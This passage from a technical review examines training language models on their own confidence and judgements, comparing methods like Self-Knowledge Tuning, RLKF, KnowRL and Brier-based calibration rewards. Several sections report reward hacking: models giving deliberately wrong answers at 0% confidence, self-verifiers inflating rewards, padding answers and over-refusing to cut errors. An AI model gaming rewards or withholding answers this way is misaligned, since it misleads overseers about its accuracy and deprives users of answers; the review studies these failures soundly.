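The right-hand side is the ordinary log loss for a two-way choice. It is lowest on average when probabilities match frequencies, so overconfidence directly increases it. For example, if the model cannot tell apart a group of answers, 70% of which are right, its average loss is 0.93 when it gives "True" a probability of 95% and 0.61 when it gives 70%.

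After tuning, p(True) separated right from wrong answers better on all five multiple-choice datasets that Zhang and colleagues tried. The AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.85 on CommonsenseQA, and from 0.51, which is close to guessing, to 0.59 on TruthfulQA.

Their evidence that judging is easier than answering comes from the same tests. Picking the option with the highest raw p(True) beat asking Llama-2 for the letter of the right option on three datasets (by 10.7 points on CommonsenseQA) and did slightly worse on the other two, which cover medicine and academic subjects. But both methods have the model choose among supplied answers, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether judging an answer is easier than writing one.

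Zhang and colleagues describe their framework as needing no external knowledge or human intervention. That is roughly right for the raw version, apart from its use of GPT-3.5 to split claims. It is wrong for the tuned version, whose 2.5 million labels all depend on reference answers. Their more limited claim, that they needed no labelled data from the tasks they tested, is easier to defend.

Self-Knowledge Tuning is like fitting a probe, since it uses labelled examples to teach the judge to read a signal the model may already contain. But it updates a language model instead of a small classifier, so it could teach the judge far more new facts. The raw version is therefore the proper test of whether a model can improve from its own judgements alone.

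### Results on biographies

In this table, "raw" labels came from p(True) before Self-Knowledge Tuning, and "tuned" labels came from p(True) after it. Claim counts are averages per biography, and FactScore is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Model and method | Right claims | Wrong claims | FactScore | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, starting point | 7.70 | 16.92 | 30.7% | 98% |
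| Llama-1, supervised fine-tuning | 8.52 | 16.52 | 32.2% | 98% |
| Llama-1, DoLa | 7.46 | 13.70 | 33.9% | 99% |
| Llama-1, FactTune-MC | 10.98 | 21.33 | 30.9% | 99% |
| Llama-1, raw | 6.21 | 13.19 | 31.3% | 100% |
| Llama-1, tuned | 8.54 | 13.49 | 38.3% | 100% |
| Llama-2, starting point | 8.84 | 12.65 | 40.5% | 99% |
| Llama-2, DoLa | 8.74 | 11.85 | 39.0% | 72% |
| Llama-2, FactTune-MC | 12.64 | 16.16 | 42.7% | 100% |
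| Llama-2, raw | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.7% | 100% |
| Llama-2, tuned | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.5% | 99% |

Training on raw judgements did no better than training on agreement, and its FactScore was within half a point of FactTune-MC's for both models. With Llama-1, it made biographies 21% shorter, but the model dropped correct and incorrect claims almost at random. Biographies averaged 6.2 correct claims and 13.2 incorrect ones, while dropping the same number at random would have left 6.1 and 13.3. Llama-2 did a little better than random dropping.

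Tuned labels gave both models their highest FactScores. Llama-1 made 3.4 fewer wrong claims per biography than at the start and 0.8 more right ones, while Llama-2 made 3.3 more right claims but also 1.8 more wrong ones. Refusals don't explain these changes, since the models answered nearly every prompt.

The comparison is not entirely fair to FactTune-MC. Here it made the biographies longer and added errors, the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found with Llama-1. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they used far fewer training prompts, covering 50 people instead of 296.

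### Do self-judgements correct popular misconceptions?

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they are better at imitating human text, including its misconceptions. If a model nonetheless represents a misconception as false, it should judge it false, and training on that judgement should make the misconception rarer in its answers.

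A version of GPT-3 trained for the purpose rated free-form answers separately for truth and informativeness, so "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts activations along directions fitted to labelled examples. The Llama-2 comparison is more reliable than the Llama-1 comparison because the Llama-1 baselines come from earlier papers.

| Model and method | Multiple choice | True | True and informative |
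|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, starting point | 25.6% | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| Llama-1, supervised fine-tuning | 24.2% | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| Llama-1, ITI | 25.9% | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| Llama-1, DoLa | 32.2% | 42.1% | 40.8% |
| Llama-1, raw | 36.6% | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Llama-1, tuned | 45.5% | 47.4% | 45.8% |
| Llama-2, starting point | 28.9% | 50.4% | 39.0% |
| Llama-2, DoLa | 31.1% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama-2, raw | 43.2% | 44.5% | 41.1% |
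| Llama-2, tuned | 44.1% | 55.1% | 53.4% |

With raw labels, Llama-2's false answers rose from 49.6% to 55.5%. True but uninformative replies fell from 11.4% to 3.4%, and most of the answers that replaced them were false. The model was withholding less but was no closer to reporting honestly. Tuned labels reduced false answers from 49.6% to 44.9%. True and informative answers rose by 14 points, with about two-thirds of the rise coming from fewer uninformative replies and the rest from fewer false ones.

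Raw judgements also had no consistent advantage over agreement between answers here. When Zhang and colleagues instead preferred the largest group of equivalent answers, 42.3% of Llama-2's answers were true and informative, slightly more than with raw p(True). For Llama-1, the figure was 31.8%, well below the 41.5% with raw p(True).

The multiple-choice gains look larger, but the two models' choices were measured differently. The starting model's choice was the option it gave the highest probability of writing, while the trained model's was the option with the highest p(True). Llama-2's tuned judge already scored 44.0% before any DPO, so the 44.1% after DPO on its labels mostly reflects ability the judge already had. In the raw version, DPO on the model's own top choices for 41 questions raised the score from about 33% to 43% with no reference answers. Training on its own judgements apparently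 can make a model better at judging misconceptions, even when it still writes them.

Some misconceptions survived even with the tuned judge. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 of Llama-2's remaining false answers. Asked what happens if you cross paths with a black cat, the model wrote that people believe it brings bad luck, which is true but doesn't answer the question. It also repeated a fraudulent paper's claim that vaccines are linked to autism. Misconceptions are probably similar to the strongly associated errors described by Cheang and colleagues, which existing detectors struggled to tell from real knowledge.

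None of this shows directly what the model represented as true. TruthfulQA measures whether answers are factually correct, so the model may represent a remaining misconception as true or may only be repeating it. A corrected answer may reflect facts or habits that the judge learned from the reference answers.

Style could also explain gains on this benchmark. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier using six such features was 68.9% accurate on a two-option version without seeing the questions. A judge could therefore improve partly by favouring answers that begin with "No". Removing the most revealing pairs left the ranking of 14 models largely unchanged (rank correlation 0.915), so the flaw does not make the scores meaningless.

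A different shortcut, picking the option that looks unlike the others, matters less here because p(True) scores each option separately. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, compares models on the old version and a new two-option version and concludes that past results were probably valid. It also notes that the highest scorers are now often the most capable models, so a high score is weaker evidence than before that a model resists misconceptions in particular.

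### Better judgements without reference answers

Self-Knowledge Tuning left open whether a judge could improve as much without reference answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, showed that it can, at least for sorting supplied answers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true/false labels $y_i$ on claims $x_i$ that maximises

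$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - \text{number of contradictions}.$$

A label scores well if the model can predict it from the labels on the other claims. A second term in the score rules out contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same maths problem both true. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time, usually keeping changes that raise the score.

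Llama-3.1-70B, fine-tuned on its own ICM labels, classified 90.9% of TruthfulQA answers correctly, compared with 92.0% when fine-tuned on the correct labels and 81.9% on labels from GPT-4o. Style cues alone are unlikely to explain a score that high. The approach fails when the labels depend on a concept the model doesn't already use. It did no better than guessing on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun.

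ICM can also provide the reward for training an assistant. The researchers had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant. The assistant's average score was about the same as that of one whose reward model was trained on production-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The labels combined honesty with helpfulness and harmlessness, so this result does not show whether the assistant became more truthful.

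A set of labels can be coherent without tracking truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B political statements that had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Although the prompt asked about accuracy, all the methods they tried except one family of probe ensembles produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. This was true even of simply asking the model. They did not test ICM, but they tested a related method that needs less compute and that another study had found about as accurate.

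In a second test, Canavan and colleagues added a note to maths problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. This is fairly direct evidence that a model's judgements can follow what people think instead of what is correct. They also found that the methods were about as confident on political opinions, which have no right answer, as on maths.

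### Judging claims during reinforcement learning

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) presents Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH). In RLFH, the current policy judges each response it has just written, whereas DPO fixes its labels before training starts. The policy splits the response into statements, labels each one correct, vague or wrong, and rates its informativeness from 1 to 5. The training algorithm, PPO, then receives a reward at the end of each statement.

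RLFH retrieves Wikipedia passages for every statement, and the policy judges the statement against them. In the published example prompt, the materials include the likely correct answer to the original question. The information about truth therefore comes from outside the policy, so RLFH does not train on an internal signal in the sense used here. The policy contributes its skill at reading evidence, which changes during training.

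The reward discourages guessing but also encourages detail. For Llama-3.1-8B, a sentence with one crucial statement (4 out of 5) gets about 0.83 for informativeness, plus 0.2 if the statement is correct or minus 2.2 if it is wrong. Including the sentence therefore raises the expected reward when the statement is more than about 57% likely to be correct, which is close to the 60% threshold in *Think Through Uncertainty*. The method description also includes intermediate rewards for hedged statements, but the published judging prompt has no labels for them, so the policy may have had little incentive to express uncertainty.

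A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the results, so that lenient self-grading by a policy would not inflate its scores. The policies were trained only on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. This table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per response, with the share of prompts answered in brackets.

| Model | HotpotQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 4.57 / 2.44 (99%) | 17.6 / 12.5 (84%) |
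| Llama-3.1-8B, after RLFH | 6.23 / 2.10 (100%) | 17.3 / 11.0 (79%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 9.13 / 4.80 (93%) | 20.9 / 23.1 (73%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after RLFH | 7.30 / 3.66 (90%) | 17.5 / 15.5 (59%) |

Llama improved on HotpotQA without withholding answers. Qwen became more accurate mostly by giving less information, and it stopped answering about a fifth of the biography prompts it had previously answered.

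Using the live policy as the judge, instead of a frozen copy of the starting model, helped little. Averaged over three datasets, Qwen's FactScore was 0.668 with either judge, while Llama's was 0.686 with the live judge and 0.675 with the frozen one. With the live judge, Llama's biographies had about two more right claims and two more wrong ones. A slightly more lenient judge would produce this result, though other explanations are possible. The researchers warn that a model could write false claims and then validate them.

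Later on-policy methods have also relied on outside checks. One that Luo and colleagues used as a baseline gives full reward if a verifier finds no contradiction between the response and retrieved documents, and none otherwise. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) does use the policy as its own verifier, scoring responses against checklists, but identifies two weaknesses in this approach. The model tends to make the same mistakes when verifying as when writing. Because both roles share weights, an update can also raise the reward by making the model answer "Yes" more often as verifier. Soft-SVeRL averages several verdicts per response and trains the verifier on labelled examples. Those examples alone did not stop the verifier from inflating the reward, so the method also penalizes "Yes" verdicts on checklist items that the response fails.

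## Training models to state their confidence and admit ignorance

Factuality tuning changes which claims a model makes, but it doesn't teach the model to say how sure it is. Other methods train the model to express its uncertainty, either by declining to answer, as in "I don't know", or by stating a probability. A model can also meet these training objectives without becoming more honest, for instance by refusing too often or by stating probabilities that match its own answering habits rather than how often it is right.

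### Learning when to refuse

In early 2024, two groups used the name Reinforcement Learning from Knowledge Feedback (RLKF) for different methods. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, reported enough detail for readers to count refusals. They had Llama-2-Chat 7B answer each question several times. For arithmetic, they checked the answers with a calculator and used the results to choose which pair of responses went into the training data.

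| Sampled answers | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| All right | Right answer | Refusal |
| Some right | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| None right | Refusal | Wrong answer |

For GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Xu and colleagues used agreement among the model's sampled answers instead of the correct answers. If more than half of the samples gave the same answer, they preferred an answer to a refusal; if fewer did, they preferred the refusal. They trained a reward model on both kinds of pairs, then used PPO with a KL penalty to train the policy against it. The samples came from the starting model, so the signal stayed fixed during training.

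The percentages in this table follow from the reported accuracy and "truthfulness", which counts right answers and refusals together. The last two columns are based on the assumption that training did not change the answers the model still gave.

| Test | Right / wrong / refused before | Right / wrong / refused after | Right answers lost per 100 extra refusals | Expected loss if refusals were random |
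|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 58.9 / 38.8 / 2.3 | 50.1 / 18.1 / 31.8 | 30 | 60 |
| Arithmetic | 36.1 / 59.4 / 4.5 | 31.9 / 11.9 / 56.2 | 8 | 38 |
| GSM8K | 24.6 / 73.8 / 1.6 | 17.0 / 40.4 / 42.6 | 19 | 25 |

Training added nothing to the model's knowledge, so it made fewer errors only because it declined to answer more often. On arithmetic and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its refusals were selective enough to come close to honest reporting. On GSM8K, where the labels came from agreement alone, they were only slightly better than random. The reward model was also weak on GSM8K. When Xu and colleagues trained it on general helpfulness data and the agreement labels, it ranked 53% of GSM8K pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. Adding the arithmetic labels raised this to 67%.

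Even the trained model's selective refusals may be based on which kinds of problem are hard, rather than on information about its own internal state. Compared with Llama-2 under a cautious system prompt, it refused less often on addition and subtraction and more often on multiplication and division. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred arithmetic responses generalised much worse, though. The fine-tuned model refused about 80% of GSM8K problems and got 4.7% right.

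*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the other RLKF method, which combines agreement among answers with a probe. The probe predicts whether the model knows the answer from the activations at the end of the question. Its accuracy was above 85% in most set-ups, but the researchers used only the top and bottom 35% of scores to sort answers, which left out the harder cases in between. The full labelling tool also compares answers with a reference answer, so the signal is only partly internal. After PPO, four of five models improved on TruthfulQA, by between 0.8 and 5.4 percentage points, and one got slightly worse. Without refusal rates, it is impossible to tell honest reporting from withholding in these scores.

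### Rewarding consistent judgements

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, removed outside labels from the reward altogether. The model writes 50 to 60 tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, guided by a few examples from a checked set of 100. It then judges each task eight times. The reward is the share of the eight judgements that match the majority:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathbf{1}\left[y_i = \text{majority verdict}\right].$$

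Reinforcement learning updates the model on these rewards, and the cycle repeats up to 30 times. This table compares the starting models with the same models after 30 rounds. The first test checks the model's verdicts on tasks it wrote, and the second uses SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Model | Own tasks, accuracy | SelfAware, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.6% → 43.0% | 56.1% → 63.1% |
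| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% → 48.3% | 62.2% → 68.3% |

The abstract's "28%" gain in accuracy is relative, and amounts to about 9 percentage points.

A model that calls every task feasible gets the maximum reward of 1.0 every time, as does one that calls every task infeasible, while a model that flips a coin gets about 0.64 on average. The formula doesn't compare the verdict with the task's intended category or with whether the model can do the task. Kale and Dhami saw the model exploit the reward in a related way, by writing very simple or very complicated tasks with wording that made agreement easy. Their filters remove repetitive tasks, tasks with telltale words such as "video", and garbled text, but wouldn't stop a model from giving every task the same verdict.

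The two tests can't fully rule this out either. Kale and Dhami sampled 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from SelfAware. F1 combines precision and recall, usually for one class, here presumably the unanswerable questions. A model that always answered "unanswerable" would then have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%, which is above the trained Llama and just below the trained Qwen. On the model's own tasks, always giving the same verdict would match the intended category half the time, which is above both trained models' scores. But the starting scores on that test are below 50%, so the scoring probably involves more than a two-way match.

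The gains could still be real, since both models improved on both tests. Separate error rates for feasible and infeasible tasks would show whether they are. The published settings also list a temperature of 0 for the eight judgements, which would make them nearly identical and the reward almost always 1. The actual runs presumably used a higher temperature, because otherwise the model could hardly have learned anything from the reward.

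### A reward for honest probabilities

A reward can rule out the uniform answer by comparing the stated confidence with what turns out to be true. A scoring rule gives a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if stating the true probability earns the best expected score. The Brier reward is a standard example:

$$1-(c-y)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The expected reward is

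$$0.7\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] + 0.3\left[1-c^2\right] = 0.3 + 1.4c - c^2.$$

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly and receives the reward $1-(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is its stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is $0.3 + 1.4c - c^2$, which reaches its maximum of 0.79 at $c = 0.7$. Claiming certainty gives 0.70 on average, and claiming 50% gives 0.75. If the reward were $1-|c-y|$ instead, its expected value would be $0.3 + 0.4c$, and the best policy would be to claim 100%.

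The Brier reward has a flaw if the model also chooses the answer. When an answer has probability $p$ of being right, a model that honestly states its confidence as $p$ earns $1 - p(1-p)$ on average, which is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1. A model can therefore earn the full reward of 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fixed this by adding a point for a right answer. Their reward is $y - (c-y)^2$, and with honest confidence its expected value is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average and a deliberately wrong one scores 0, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer with an honest probability. They prove that this works for suitably bounded proper scores, but it fails for the logarithmic score because that score's penalty for a confident error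 has no limit.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA with some of the relevant passages missing. The table compares this reward with the usual reward for correctness alone. The "other tasks" columns are averages over six datasets that the model did not train on.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
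| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model's accuracy shows that it did not become better calibrated by giving up on questions. Its average error on other tasks is still large, at 0.21, but the correctness reward made calibration on those tasks worse than before training.

The training seems to have improved the model's stated confidence more than the underlying signal. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the model trained for correctness already ranked its answers well (AUROC 0.72), slightly better than the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier term (0.69). But the token probabilities were poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.36. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) similarly suggests, from an analysis of activations, that the pretrained model already has the signal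 and that calibration training improves how the model turns it into a stated number. After training, most of the remaining errors were low-confidence, which is honest reporting in the sense used here.

### When calibration pays for wrong answers

In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues compared 12 confidence rewards with a correctness-only reward in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained three small models, but the fullest results are for Qwen2.5-3B. These are its accuracies on questions from another modified version of HotpotQA.

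| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the Brier reward alone, the model learned to give wrong answers on purpose. Doubling the weight of the Brier term brought this behavior back for hard questions. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5, so a model with a 30% chance of being right earns a higher expected reward by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. In some runs the model wrote "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Its reports were perfectly calibrated, but it was withholding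 answers it might have got right.

Theory predicted which rewards were vulnerable to this, but not how badly each run would go. The double-weighted Brier reward barely reduced accuracy on the BigMath maths problems but cut it to zero on another set, DeepMath-103K. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, which is safe in theory, cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. A reward that weighted correctness and the Brier score equally kept accuracy close to the correctness-only level on all four datasets. The correctness-only reward left the model the most overconfident, as Tan and colleagues expected.

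Tan and colleagues also relate stated probabilities to refusals, using a quiz that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. The quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. Correctness plus Brier equals the total score over the quizzes for all thresholds $t$, each weighted by $2(1-t)$. Stating 70% is equivalent to answering every quiz with a threshold below 0.7 and abstaining on the rest. With a model trained this way, whoever reads the number decides when it should count as a refusal, whereas RLKF fixes that decision during training.

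### Matching only the model's own confidence

Computing any of these rewards requires knowing the right answer. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models to be consistent with themselves, treats calibration as the exception among its examples because a model can't compute the correctness of its own answers. Other researchers train stated confidence to match the model's own consistency, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) separates these methods from those that train it to match correctness.

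Suppose the reward is $1-(c-g)^2$, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $g$ is the share of resampled answers that agree with the one given. Gemma wrote "BMW" about 76% of the time when asked who produces the Volvo B58. If it stated "BMW, 76% confident", it would earn the full reward because its confidence matches how often it gives that answer, even though the answer is always wrong. If $g$ comes from the network being trained, the model can also raise $c$ and $g$ together by giving the same answer every time and claiming 100% confidence.

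Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train for this kind of match in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. To address that problem, they added rewards for correctness and for a Brier score. Their method also gives extra weight to good responses when the model correctly predicts how faithful its own stated confidence is. On a score where 1 means that stated confidence matches resampling, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83 on average over ten datasets, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 57%.

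That result depended on the training questions, which the model had helped to select by rating how well its hedging matched its confidence. With random questions from the same dataset, faithfulness still rose to 0.76, but accuracy fell to 23%. The average squared error between confidence and correctness was 0.18, the lowest of the Qwen3-8B versions in that comparison. A model that is right 23% of the time could get about the same figure by assigning 23% confidence to every answer (0.23 × 0.77 ≈ 0.18). So a model can become much less accurate while its faithfulness and calibration both appear to improve.

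### What GRPO and DPO do to confidence

Most methods in use train with GRPO or DPO, so it matters whether these algorithms damage the confidence a model starts with. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same 35,000 examples. The table gives averages over seven tasks.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
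| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

They conclude that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, which is true mainly in comparison with supervised fine-tuning.

Their explanation starts from what each method optimises. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning maximises reward, so it keeps shifting probability to whichever response has a slightly higher reward until the model is nearly certain. DPO depends only on how much the preferred response gains in probability relative to the rejected one, not on the absolute probability of either.

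The argument about reinforcement learning is too general, because the outcome depends on the reward. For questions such as "Is this answer correct?", the GRPO run gave 1 point for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model says "Yes" with probability $q$, the expected reward is $0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. The improper reward $1-|c-y|$ gives the same formula. The supervised run used the log loss on the same questions, which is a proper score, so the two runs differ in the type of score as well as the training method.

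A similar calculation supports Xie and colleagues' argument about DPO. Suppose "Yes" is the preferred verdict for 70% of a group of answers the model can't tell apart, and "No" for the rest. DPO's loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" equals 0.7. Each score is $\beta$ times a log ratio, so the log odds of "Yes" have to rise by $\log(7/3)/\beta$. With their $\beta$ of 0.05, this is about 17, which turns even odds into more than 20 million to 1. Training for 1,600 steps may not raise the odds that far, but it pushes them in that direction. Self-Knowledge Tuning avoids the problem because its loss has no reference model and effectively sets $\beta$ to 1.

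Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. They used a proper reward, the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual result. Calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 with two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO.

The difference came from the step in which GRPO divides the gap between each response's reward and the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the sampled predictions range from 80% to 95%. The highest and lowest logarithmic rewards differ by about 0.17 if the event happens and about 1.4 if it doesn't. The division makes the two cases count about equally, which removes most of the extra penalty for overconfidence. Without this step, GRPO's calibration error was also 0.04. Liu and colleagues and Tan and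 colleagues both left the step out.

Two details weaken the evidence against GRPO and DPO further:

- Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration error under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy. On TriviaQA without supporting documents, accuracy stayed at 54% under GRPO, yet calibration error still fell from 0.255 to 0.191.
- For GSM8K and TriviaQA, the rejected answer in each DPO pair was an empty string. These pairs teach the model to write something instead of nothing, and contain no contrast between right and wrong answers. Only the separate yes/no pairs supplied one.

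The empty strings could matter a great deal, because nearly all of DPO's loss in AUROC came from GSM8K, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks hardly changed (0.812 before and 0.811 after). But the empty strings may not be the cause, since TriviaQA had them too and its AUROC rose slightly. The GSM8K AUROC is also less certain because the DPO model got only about 6% of those problems wrong. Whatever the cause, this is weak evidence that DPO in general makes a model worse at recognising its errors. The model tested here had already been through reinforcement learning. A fair test would start from one that had not, use real wrong answers as the rejected ones, and include a GRPO run with a proper reward.

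### Using confidence as a training label

The damage is clearer in the size of the confidence values than in their order. Xie and colleagues sorted the GRPO-trained model's TriviaQA answers into ten equal groups by confidence. Average confidence was 0.00 in the group that was right 14% of the time and 0.01 in the group that was right 44% of the time. The next group was right 67% of the time and had an average confidence of 0.96. The AUROC, which depends only on the order, was still 0.87.

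Labels that depend only on which of two single answers has the higher confidence can still be correct despite this. Methods that average confidence over the claims in a biography, as FactTune-MC and *Self-Alignment for Factuality* do, are more likely to go wrong, because a claim with a 44% chance of being true would count no more than one with a 14% chance. Thresholds are affected most. In a test where the model looked up documents if its confidence was below a threshold, the starting model did so 25% of the time at a threshold of 0.1 and only 31% of the time at 0.9. After supervised fine-tuning, those figures were 2% and 84%. A rule such as "include a claim if it is at least 60% likely to be true" therefore needs calibrated confidence to work.

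Both of those factuality methods took their labels from a frozen model, which prevents the confidence from shifting during training. This doesn't correct confidence that was already distorted, a risk for most chat models because they have been through some form of preference training. Using the trained policy to produce another round of labels adds a new distortion, which may have contributed to ACPO's lower accuracy in its second round. Xie and colleagues recommend a short stage of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead trains calibration alongside correctness. It takes confidence from the model's output distribution, so the calibration loss can adjust the model directly instead of through a reward for a sampled number.

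Both remedies need questions with known answers, which self-labelling was supposed to make unnecessary. But the questions don't have to come from the target task. Zhang and colleagues tuned their judge on general questions and got better labels for biographies. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, and its calibration error fell by about half on tasks that weren't in its training.

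## Training with the model's own certainty as the only reward

Some methods reward a model only for being certain, so they need no known answers. They raise confidence on purpose, in the hope that accuracy will rise with it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident as a side effect. Accuracy often does rise in short training runs, but in longer ones it usually falls while certainty keeps rising. In recent work, researchers disagree about when this has to happen.

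### Self-certainty in place of a checked answer

When researchers train a model on maths with GRPO, they usually reward a sampled solution if its final answer matches a reference answer. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced that check with a score called self-certainty. Their method, Intuitor, gives a response $o$ to a question $q$ the reward

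$$u(q,o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j \in V} \log\big(|V| \, \pi(j \mid q, o_{<i})\big),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $U$ gives every token in it the same probability. The score is zero if the model finds all next tokens equally likely, and it grows as the probabilities concentrate. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08. It makes no difference which token the model favours, so a confident mistake scores as well as a confident correct step. The score also has no upper limit, because it keeps rising as the unlikely tokens approach zero.

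Training on self-certainty looked promising because earlier work had found that models tend to be less certain about unfamiliar questions, and that self-certainty worked well for picking the best of many sampled answers. Zhao and colleagues also expected that a model could become more certain by writing out its reasoning in more detail, which should make its answers more reliable. But training, unlike picking among answers, changes the probabilities that the score is computed from, so a score that ranks answers well at the start may stop doing so.

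Majority voting is the main alternative. The model answers a question several times, and a response earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. Zuo and colleagues introduced this reward in 2025 under the name TTRL. It resembles the agreement score in FactTune-MC, except that the votes come from the model being trained and so change as it trains. Majority voting requires final answers that a program can compare, while self-certainty requires only token probabilities.

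Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model (one that has only been pretrained), on 7,500 maths problems for 58 steps, about one pass through the data. The last two columns show results for skills that the training problems did not cover.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | Writing code | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
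| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On maths, training on majority votes nearly matched training on true answers, and training on self-certainty was 2 to 3 points behind. Self-certainty did better on code, but that result is fragile, because without a KL penalty the score for writing code was 8.1%, below the untrained model's. Some of the improvement probably comes from following instructions better. In one published example, the model trained on true answers returned the code template unfilled, while the Intuitor model wrote a program. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, and this seems to be mostly because it learned to stop answering chat prompts with repetitive nonsense.

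When a frozen copy of the starting model supplied the scores, the policy learned after about 100 updates to pad its answers with an extra, already solved problem, and its accuracy collapsed. Surprisingly, this did not happen with live scores, which come from the model being trained. One reason may be that GRPO only makes a response more likely if the model is more certain of it than of the others in its group, and does not adjust the network to raise the score itself. When Zhao and colleagues trained the network to raise self-certainty directly, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed.

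At the end of the main runs, after 58 steps, self-certainty still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and it did so better in the model trained on self-certainty than in the model trained on true answers.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

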